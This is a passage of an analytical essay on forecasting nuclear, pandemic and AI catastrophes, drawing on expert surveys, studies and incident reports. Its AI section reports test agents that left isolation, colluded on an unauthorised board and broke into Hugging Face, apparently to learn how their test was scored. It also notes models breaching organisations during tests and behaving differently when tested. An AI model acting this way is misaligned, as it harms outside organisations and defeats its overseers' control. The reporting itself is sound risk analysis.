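The study also used reciprocal scoring, which rates experts on how well they predict their colleagues' forecasts, and the results conflicted. Experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' median estimate for a catastrophe gave much higher estimates than the rest. But experts who were better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts for 2030 also tended to give higher estimates. The scores could therefore be used to justify trusting either the higher or the lower estimates.

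### Agreement about what to do

The participants forecast the effects of six general policies. Williams and colleagues asked them to count only what each policy would cause, not what its adoption might reveal about relations between governments.

| Policy | Reduction in risk, median expert | Reduction in risk, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% |
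| Reviews of how each state could use nuclear weapons by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear states ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| US president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% | 3% |
| All six | 50% | 42% |

Experts and superforecasters both preferred the communications network and the reviews to the other policies. When participants ranked policies for $500 million of funding, 70% of experts and 77% of superforecasters put the network in their top three.

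They agreed on this despite very different views of what the money would achieve. The median expert thought it would raise the chance of getting the network from 15% to 25%. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the network would remove a quarter of it, the money would cut the risk by about 0.125 percentage points. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.012 points, a tenth as much. This difference would matter to a funder choosing between nuclear policy and pandemic preparation, though not to one choosing among the six policies.

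The agreement could also reflect who took part. The survey was only in English, and it reached very few people from eastern Europe or East Asia. Williams and colleagues admit that their list of policies leaned towards limiting nuclear forces, while some experts think stronger forces would make war less likely. More experienced experts were more sceptical that the policies would help.

### The National Academies' verdict

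Hellman had proposed that prestigious scientific bodies estimate the risk of nuclear deterrence failing. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to order the National Academies report. The committee's task was to judge the methods, so it didn't produce an estimate.

The National Academies concluded that a figure for the overall risk of nuclear war "may have little or no policy relevance" because there is too little direct evidence and decision-makers may be unwilling or unable to take the uncertainty into account. The committee had more confidence in narrower questions, such as whether a command system's communications work as intended. It also thought comparing options may be more useful than estimating absolute risks.

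But the committee notes that experts also disagree about comparisons, such as whether building more nuclear weapons or missile defences raises or lowers the risk. A comparison is easier than an absolute estimate when a measure affects one well-understood factor, such as the reliability of a radar, but it may be no easier when the effect depends on how a rival government responds.

### From war to extinction

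A nuclear war might kill thousands of people or billions, so forecasters have to estimate separately whether one will start, how large it will become and whether it will kill everyone. In the 2024 survey, the median expert said that a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 would multiply the risk of catastrophe by four, from 5% to about 20%. The typical expert would still expect fewer than 10 million deaths. Participants in the XPT forecast nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction separately, and thought extinction was far less likely.

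Whether a large nuclear war could kill everyone depends heavily on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The National Academies report that recent climate models support the basic findings of the 1980s, and that attacks on tens to hundreds of cities could put hundreds of millions of people at risk of starvation. Starvation on that scale would be a catastrophe, but far short of extinction. The committee also found that researchers understand the social and political effects poorly, and that serious studies of the consequences almost stopped after the Cold War.

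Some of this uncertainty is easier to reduce than uncertainty about whether a war will start. Scientists have observed large wildfires lifting soot into the upper atmosphere, where it can stay for weeks or months. They can use these fires to test part of the theory without a war.

### Acting without an agreed number

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They didn't have to agree on the probability of nuclear war first, because they had seen that slow, unclear messages could make a crisis worse, and a direct line was cheap and unlikely to do much harm.

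Other precautions have a similar justification. In 2022 the United States announced a review of the safety and reliability of its nuclear weapons and warning systems. It also promised to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because nuclear powers rely on some satellites for early warning. To justify each measure, people have to identify a route to war and predict that the measure would make that route less likely. That prediction can be wrong. Sceptics in the 2024 survey pointed out that some governments haven't used existing hotlines, and that others might use a new network to spread false information.

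It is harder to avoid estimating probabilities when a precaution against one kind of war could make another more likely. For example, a country could promise never to launch missiles on the basis of a warning alone. This would protect it against false alarms, but might tempt an enemy to try to destroy the missiles on the ground. Suppose the promise would halve the risk of accidental war and raise the risk of deliberate war by a tenth. It would reduce the total risk only if accidental war was more than a fifth as likely as deliberate war. A government could make that choice without knowing whether the total risk was 0.1% or 1% a year, but it would still need to forecast the ratio of the two risks and its enemy's reaction.

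## Pandemics: knowing that one will come but not when

Historians have recorded hundreds of epidemics, whereas there are no nuclear wars to count. From that record we can estimate roughly how often severe epidemics happen, but not the date of the next one. Pandemics are therefore a good test of whether people can prepare for a danger without knowing when it will arrive.

### Four centuries of epidemics

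In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues gathered records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics mainly because vaccines and effective treatments ended many of them, and they wanted to study how diseases behave without such measures. For each epidemic with a known death toll, they calculated its intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 was the most intense, killing about 5.7 of every 1,000 people per year.

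More intense epidemics are rarer, but among the largest, doubling the intensity cuts the frequency by only about 40%. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period studied. Marani and colleagues estimated today's risk by combining the historical distribution of intensities with the number of epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average gap today | Chance in 100 years | Chance if new epidemics became three times as common |
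|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, from reported deaths | 59 years | 82% | over 99% |
| Covid without lockdowns and similar measures | 209 years | 38% | 76% |
| 1918 influenza | 400 years | 22% | 55% |

The percentages in the middle row come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its figures in the same way. The paper's summary gives 38% as the lifetime chance of a pandemic "similar to COVID-19", but that figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19. The factor of eight comes from models of what would have happened in some countries if nobody had tried to slow the virus.

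The 59-year figure is based on about 3.5 million reported deaths in the first 72 weeks. If Covid killed more than 25 million people, as Ord thinks, and most of them died within three years, its intensity was about three times higher, and the average gap would be well over a century.

A government can work out whether to prepare for a pandemic without knowing when it will come. Suppose a pandemic like Covid does $10 trillion of damage and comes every 59 years on average, and a permanent programme costing $5 billion a year would prevent a tenth of the damage. Over 59 years, the programme would cost $295 billion and save $1 trillion. With five years' notice, the government could pay for only the last five years, which would cost $25 billion instead. Knowing the date would therefore save $270 billion, but the programme is worth funding without it.

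If the programme cost $20 billion a year, it would cost $1.18 trillion between pandemics, which is more than it saves. It would then make sense only with a warning. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out any benefit against smaller epidemics.)

### How bad the next one could be

The programme's value depends on how much damage a pandemic does, which past averages predict poorly. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million because a few enormous epidemics caused most of the deaths.

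Cirillo and Taleb found that the largest epidemic accounts for a substantial part of total deaths however many epidemics they include. Taken literally, this implies an infinite average toll, which is impossible because a disease can't kill more people than there are. They adjusted for this limit and estimated the tail from epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. In that range they expect an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics, the estimated average is 7 million, compared with a recorded 4.9 million.

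Their estimate corresponds to a tail index of about 0.62, below the critical value of 1. But it comes from only 25 epidemics, and a 95% range based on their standard error runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. They also recalculated the index 10,000 times, randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% each time, and kept getting values below 1. Errors in old chronicles therefore probably don't matter much, but this test doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few large epidemics.

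Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a different curve, the log-normal, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. It makes extremely large epidemics less likely and has a finite average. When he simulated 72 epidemics from this curve, they looked just like the real ones on Cirillo and Taleb's tests. Cirillo and Taleb's kind of curve did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

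Even if Corral's objection is right, the average toll of past epidemics is a poor guide to future ones. The curve he fitted has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 14 million if the toll can't exceed the world's population, well above the recorded average of 4.9 million. The two sides disagree about the mathematics of the tail, but planners should conclude from either analysis that the next big epidemic could be much worse than a typical one.

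The shape matters far more for anyone who wants the probability of something close to extinction. In a conference abstract from April 2021, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would happen about once in 12,000 years or a little more often, even if people could begin distributing a vaccine within a year. Killing half of humanity in a year would be about 88 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. With their tail index of 0.71, a rough version of the calculation is

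400 years × 88^0.71 ≈ 9,600 years.

An index of 1 gives 35,000 years, and an index of 1.5 gives 330,000. No recorded epidemic comes close to this intensity, so the data can't show whether the curve continues that far.

People also disagree about whether past epidemics are the right reference class. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the XPT's biological questions with the Forecasting Research Institute, teams usually started from a historical rate that implied a 20–24% chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of people by 2100. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reports that the superforecasters' median for a natural pathogen was only 3.6%. Many thought modern medicine had made the historical rate obsolete.

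### What people knew before Covid

Experts had identified the hazard well before 2020. Outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012 had shown that coronaviruses from animals could kill people. In *A new twenty-first century science for effective epidemic response* (November 2019), Bedford, Farrar and colleagues wrote that epidemics would become more frequent and harder to contain because of travel, urbanisation, climate change and weak public health systems, among other causes. Crimson Contagion, a US government simulation of an influenza pandemic that year, also exposed likely shortages of masks and ventilators.

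Nobody knew when the pandemic would come, and people were wrong about which countries would cope. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to deal with epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both later had far more deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

Three countries are too few to show that the scores were worthless. A fair test would also adjust for the age of each population and for unreported deaths. But the index mostly measured things like laboratories, plans and hospitals. To predict a country's death toll, a forecaster would also have needed to judge how quickly its leaders would act and whether people would follow the rules, and to consider that an island can close its borders more easily.

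### What forecasters said in early 2020

On 31 January 2020, a forecaster who writes the blog Commoncog gave an 80% chance that China would have at least 8,000 cases by the end of February, and a 75% chance that there would be no new cases by the end of April. The first forecast came true within days, but he later decided that he had been right by pure chance, because he had assumed the outbreak would go like SARS.

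SARS was the obvious comparison for Covid, since it was a similar virus from the same country, but the two differed in the feature that mattered most, which was when people spread them. People with SARS mostly infected others after they had become clearly ill, so doctors could stop it by isolating patients, while people with Covid often infected others before they felt sick.

On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters estimated a 3% chance that more than 200,000 Covid-19 cases would be reported by 20 March. According to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, they saw no reason to change this estimate two weeks later. The count passed 200,000 before the deadline.

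The case counts help explain their mistake. The World Health Organization had then counted about 75,000 cases in China, where the epidemic was slowing, and only about 1,000 elsewhere. To reach 200,000, cases outside China had to grow more than a hundredfold in a month, doubling about every four days. The total appeared to be leveling off, and only someone who looked at the other countries separately would have seen far more reason to worry, although a thousand cases scattered over more than 20 countries was thin evidence.

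One bad miss doesn't prove that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) points out that investors missed it too, since the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. The refusal to revise is harder to excuse, because by early March there were large outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea.

Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey report in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis* that the forecasting site Metaculus, which two of them co-founded, had collected more than 18,000 Covid predictions since late January. But having many forecasts doesn't help much if everyone starts from the same wrong comparison.

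### When a 3% chance should have been enough

A forecast can be badly wrong and still good enough to act on. Suppose that in February 2020 a government could order $100 million of masks, which would save $10 billion if the virus spread widely. The order is worthwhile if the chance of the virus spreading widely is above 1%. Even a minister who took the 3% forecast as that chance should have bought the masks.

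Suppose that closing schools and cancelling events would cost $20 billion, and would save $200 billion if a pandemic followed. These measures are worthwhile only if the chance of a pandemic is above 10%. A minister who believed a forecast of 3% would reasonably have waited, and would have lost valuable weeks because the forecast was wrong.

The shortage of masks was therefore mostly a failure to act. People had foreseen it, masks were fairly cheap, and governments could have bought them years earlier without any forecast about 2020. The late lockdowns were more a failure of prediction, at least until early March. After that, everyone could see the outbreak in northern Italy, and governments that still waited could not attribute the delay to poor forecasts.

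### Engineered pathogens

The historical record is much less useful for pathogens that people create or modify, because what evolution has produced may be a poor guide to what a person could do deliberately. Williams reports that most XPT teams used a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons, because no attack had ever killed as many people as the question specified. Unsuccessful attempts are hard to count, and technology is changing how many people could succeed.

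The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study relied instead on the judgement of 46 experts and of 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, and then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% a year to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on a virology test. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

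Two of the safeguards are politically difficult. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders. The forecast is for all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much either of these would achieve alone.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) then tested AI on the virology questions and found that it already matched the top team, years before most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second threshold, which involved long written questions about biological threats.

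If the experts meant what they said, they should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. It isn't clear that experts did. Later in 2025, the institute asked a panel with a different makeup almost the same question, except that it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before anyone knew the test result. Perhaps the second panel hadn't taken in the news, or perhaps people take a test score less seriously once an AI system has achieved it. Either way, a government that had planned to act when experts became more worried could still have been waiting after the warning sign appeared.

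The benefit of the safeguards also depends on how far death tolls exceed the threshold of 100,000, which is uncertain. The safeguards lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which saves at least 850 lives a year in expectation. If human-caused epidemics had the same tail as those Cirillo and Taleb studied, the average toll above the threshold would be about 19 million, and the safeguards would save about 160,000 lives a year. There is no particular reason to think the tails are the same, so the benefit could be anywhere in this range or above it.

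### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help a beginner at a laboratory bench, which a high score on a written test doesn't show. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

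The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers later added an analysis that estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

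Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Groups this size are big enough to reliably detect AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 20%, but detecting a rise to 13% would take roughly 250 people in each group. The result is good evidence that these models didn't transform what novices could do, but AI could still have doubled their chance of success.

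Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked the 77 people on the second panel mentioned above to predict the results, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, even about how people without AI would do. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

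In the same year, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A general rule such as "experts underestimate AI" would have corrected the first error and made the second worse. Forecasters need to be clear about whether they are predicting test scores or practical help, because test scores are available first but the danger depends on what people can do with a system.

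After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants had also estimated what the risk would be if a 2026 trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median was 0.7%. The trial result was informative, but even a fivefold benefit would only about double their original estimate, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

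The result also dates quickly. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial tested only whether AI helps novices, and a team of experts might get more out of the same models. He suggests running such trials about twice a year, although this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

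### Defences that don't need the pathogen's name

Some defences work against diseases that nobody has identified. For example, laboratories can sequence the genetic material in a city's sewage and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. Other defences don't work until people have identified the disease.

| Measure | What people need to know first |
|---|---|
| Sequencing sewage | That the pathogen leaves genetic traces there |
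| Masks and ventilation | That it spreads through the air |
| Screening DNA orders | Which sequences are dangerous |
| Stockpiled vaccine | Almost exactly which pathogen will come |

Monitoring matters because pathogens often spread for some time before anyone diagnoses them (Gardy and Loman, 2017, *Towards a genomics-informed, real-time, global pathogen surveillance system*). Ebola and Zika both did. Suppose infections double every four days, and doctors would notice a new disease once one person in 1,000 had caught it. Sewage monitoring that detected it at one in 10,000 would give about 13 days' extra warning. That is too little time to make a vaccine but enough to hand out stockpiled masks. The extra warning could be much longer for a disease whose symptoms take months to appear, because doctors would notice it so late.

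Biologists have disagreed about whether to look for the next pandemic virus before it reaches people. KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance* summarises a 2018 article in which Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that no amount of sequencing could reveal when or where the next outbreak would appear. They thought surveys of animal viruses would teach scientists a lot about evolution, but that the money would do more good if spent on monitoring people for disease.

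Shaman (2018), in *Pandemic preparedness and forecast*, saw more use for prediction. Maps of where dangerous viruses are likely to emerge can show health agencies where to concentrate their work, even if they can't predict when. He also wanted systems that forecast how an outbreak will grow and spread once it has begun. Covid showed how much these short-range forecasts can matter, and people can check them within weeks.

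An attacker can't evade general monitoring for engineered pathogens just by choosing an unexpected one. But monitoring works only after people are infected, whereas screening DNA orders could prevent an attack. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes requiring American DNA suppliers to screen every order above a short length and verify their customers, as well as building systems to detect outbreaks early.

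A permanent defence has to be maintained through the years between pandemics. Three years into the Covid pandemic, the Tony Blair Institute warned that attention had moved on and that countries could lose the chance to build lasting monitoring systems. If a pandemic as intense as Covid occurs once every 59 years on average, as Marani and colleagues estimate, a government that cuts the monitoring budget has about a 92% chance of finishing a five-year term without a new one.

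## AI: forecasts of capabilities, accidents and loss of control

Governments can prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, partly because epidemics have recurred for centuries. AI has no comparable record, and AI systems change within months. A warning about AI is useful only if people can act on it before newer models make it out of date.

### What an expert panel expected

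Many surveys question different people each time, so the median can change even if nobody changes their mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this by questioning the same people repeatedly for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the questions resolve within a year or two, so the organisers can see who was right and then look at those people's forecasts for the more distant future.

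In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The organisers concluded in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

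Luck probably doesn't explain the whole error, even though the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time.

Other forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several with what happened:

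| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI reliably completes 3-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | April |
| AI solves a major open maths problem around 2054 | Possibly September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a separate survey of AI researchers, and mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the solution. Todd, a panel member, adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

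He scored these forecasts in October, which exaggerates the pattern for the same reason the early olympiad result did. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may still prove too high.

He blames some of his errors on extending benchmark scores in a straight line. Suppose an AI starts with a score of 5% and its odds of solving a problem double every four months. The score rises to 9.5% after four months, a gain of 4.5 points. Someone who expected the same gain every four months would predict 32% after two years, but the actual score would be 77%.

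The panel's longer-range forecasts remain cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert's middle estimate for the date is 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at about 40%.

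Forecasts that depend on the panel's later opinion are easy to misread. In one, panellists estimated what share of the panel would eventually describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and the organisers first reported the answers as the probability of each rate of progress. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 25%, however likely they thought rapid progress was. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the mistake after readers, including titotal, explained it.

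### A scenario that its authors kept regrading

In April 2025, researchers at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the next few years in which AI agents speed up AI research, the research produces better agents, and AI surpasses people in 2027. By then, one author's median forecast was already 2028, and others' were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

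For a while, progress seemed slower than the scenario had predicted. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026 the group estimated that progress was running at about two thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that pace, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after its publication, would happen in early 2029.

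The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already dismissed the scenario in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, arguing that American policy had been built around a fantasy and needed rethinking. He had a point about how people used the story, since a vivid account with dates can easily make a fast case look like the expected one. But a later median forecast doesn't refute a scenario that its authors had never thought more likely than not.

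### When models outgrow the test

Forecasters had relied heavily on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving systems software tasks and fitting a curve that relates their success to how long skilled people need for the same tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later reduced its values for recent models by up to 20%.

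METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and could conclude only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose an AI's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long. If its 50% horizon is H hours, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

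H ÷ (H + t).

Now give several systems ten tasks of 16 hours each:

| True 50% horizon | Average number of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 |
| 16 hours | 5 |
| 64 hours | 8 |
| 160 hours | 9.1 |
| 1,600 hours | 9.9 |

The weaker of the last two systems can do a month's work and the stronger can do most of a year's, but their expected scores on the test differ by less than one task. The stronger system would be only about 2.3 times as likely to get a perfect score. Harder tasks would distinguish them better, but someone would have to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes a person.

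Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that using time horizons to predict coding automation has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be for a company to replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon's growth will accelerate.

They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their method assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would work 2 times as fast after one doubling and 3 times as fast after the next. But the companies hold most of the evidence needed to measure the speed-up.

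### The same forecasters change their minds

METR got access to some of that evidence at Anthropic and, after an 11-week investigation, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not.

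Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That sounds inconsistent with progress only doubling, but people can't speed up every part of research equally. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go

1 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

In this simple model, even if AI did the same 45% of the work infinitely fast, the overall speedup would be only 1.8 times. Progress would accelerate much further only if AI took over more of the remaining work. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this.

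Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reversed the conclusion that progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the fastest of their models had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

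All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined such a researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Forecasters should revise their estimates substantially when something very surprising happens, so the change doesn't show that Lifland was careless. But a company that had used his earlier median to schedule four years of safety work would have found in November that it might have only one year.

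The new date depends heavily on one investigation of one company. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and worries about extinction, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. The length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He points out that a benchmark needs tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

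Both findings could be true. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the one company METR examined, and AI can speed up a team without completing long tasks on its own. To find out whether the acceleration is general, someone would have to make both measurements at the same company.

Outsiders may also be late to learn about rapid progress. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's team hadn't expected such a large effect.

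In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review 113 days after that date. At 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, AI would advance as much in 113 days as it previously did in about seven months.

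### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

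People had identified the general hazard. MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and published the results a month before the break-in. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often among the experts' top three concerns. One participant worried that if 100 or 200 agents in different countries were linked, nobody would know what was going on.

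That is very close to what happened, but the warning was about agents spread around the world and gave no date or probability. The probabilities in the study covered broad categories, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide which test to stop. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories overlap, though, so the experts may not have believed the overall chance was that high.

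In February, OpenAI had treated a new model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the *International AI Safety Report* had warned that models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Someone who put these warnings together could have foreseen that a cybersecurity test might go wrong.

The most specific precedent was not yet public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Other companies could have used those cases to check their own tests only if they had heard about them before July.

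OpenAI changed much more after the break-in than before it. In August, it paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, but neither measure prevented the September incident described earlier. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer train its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks" (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026).

A company can keep an AI agent off the internet without forecasting what the agent would do there. This may make training slower or less useful, so the company needs some idea of the risk to decide whether the precaution is worthwhile, but a rough idea is enough. Similarly, before Covid, people knew enough to justify stocking more masks, even though they couldn't predict the date or details of the pandemic.

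Forecasters can also count small accidents. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock. AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. Organisers can check the forecasts of small losses, which may reveal something about the larger ones.

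Estimating the probability of the largest losses still requires extrapolating from smaller ones. With a tail index of 1, a loss 100 times as large is a hundredth as likely, but with an index of 0.5 it is a tenth as likely. This calculation also assumes that a disaster is a bigger version of an accident. An AI system that resisted human control might cause hardly any small losses before a disaster, particularly if it could tell that people were testing it.

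The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford contrasts this with the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade is greater than 10%.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

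| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

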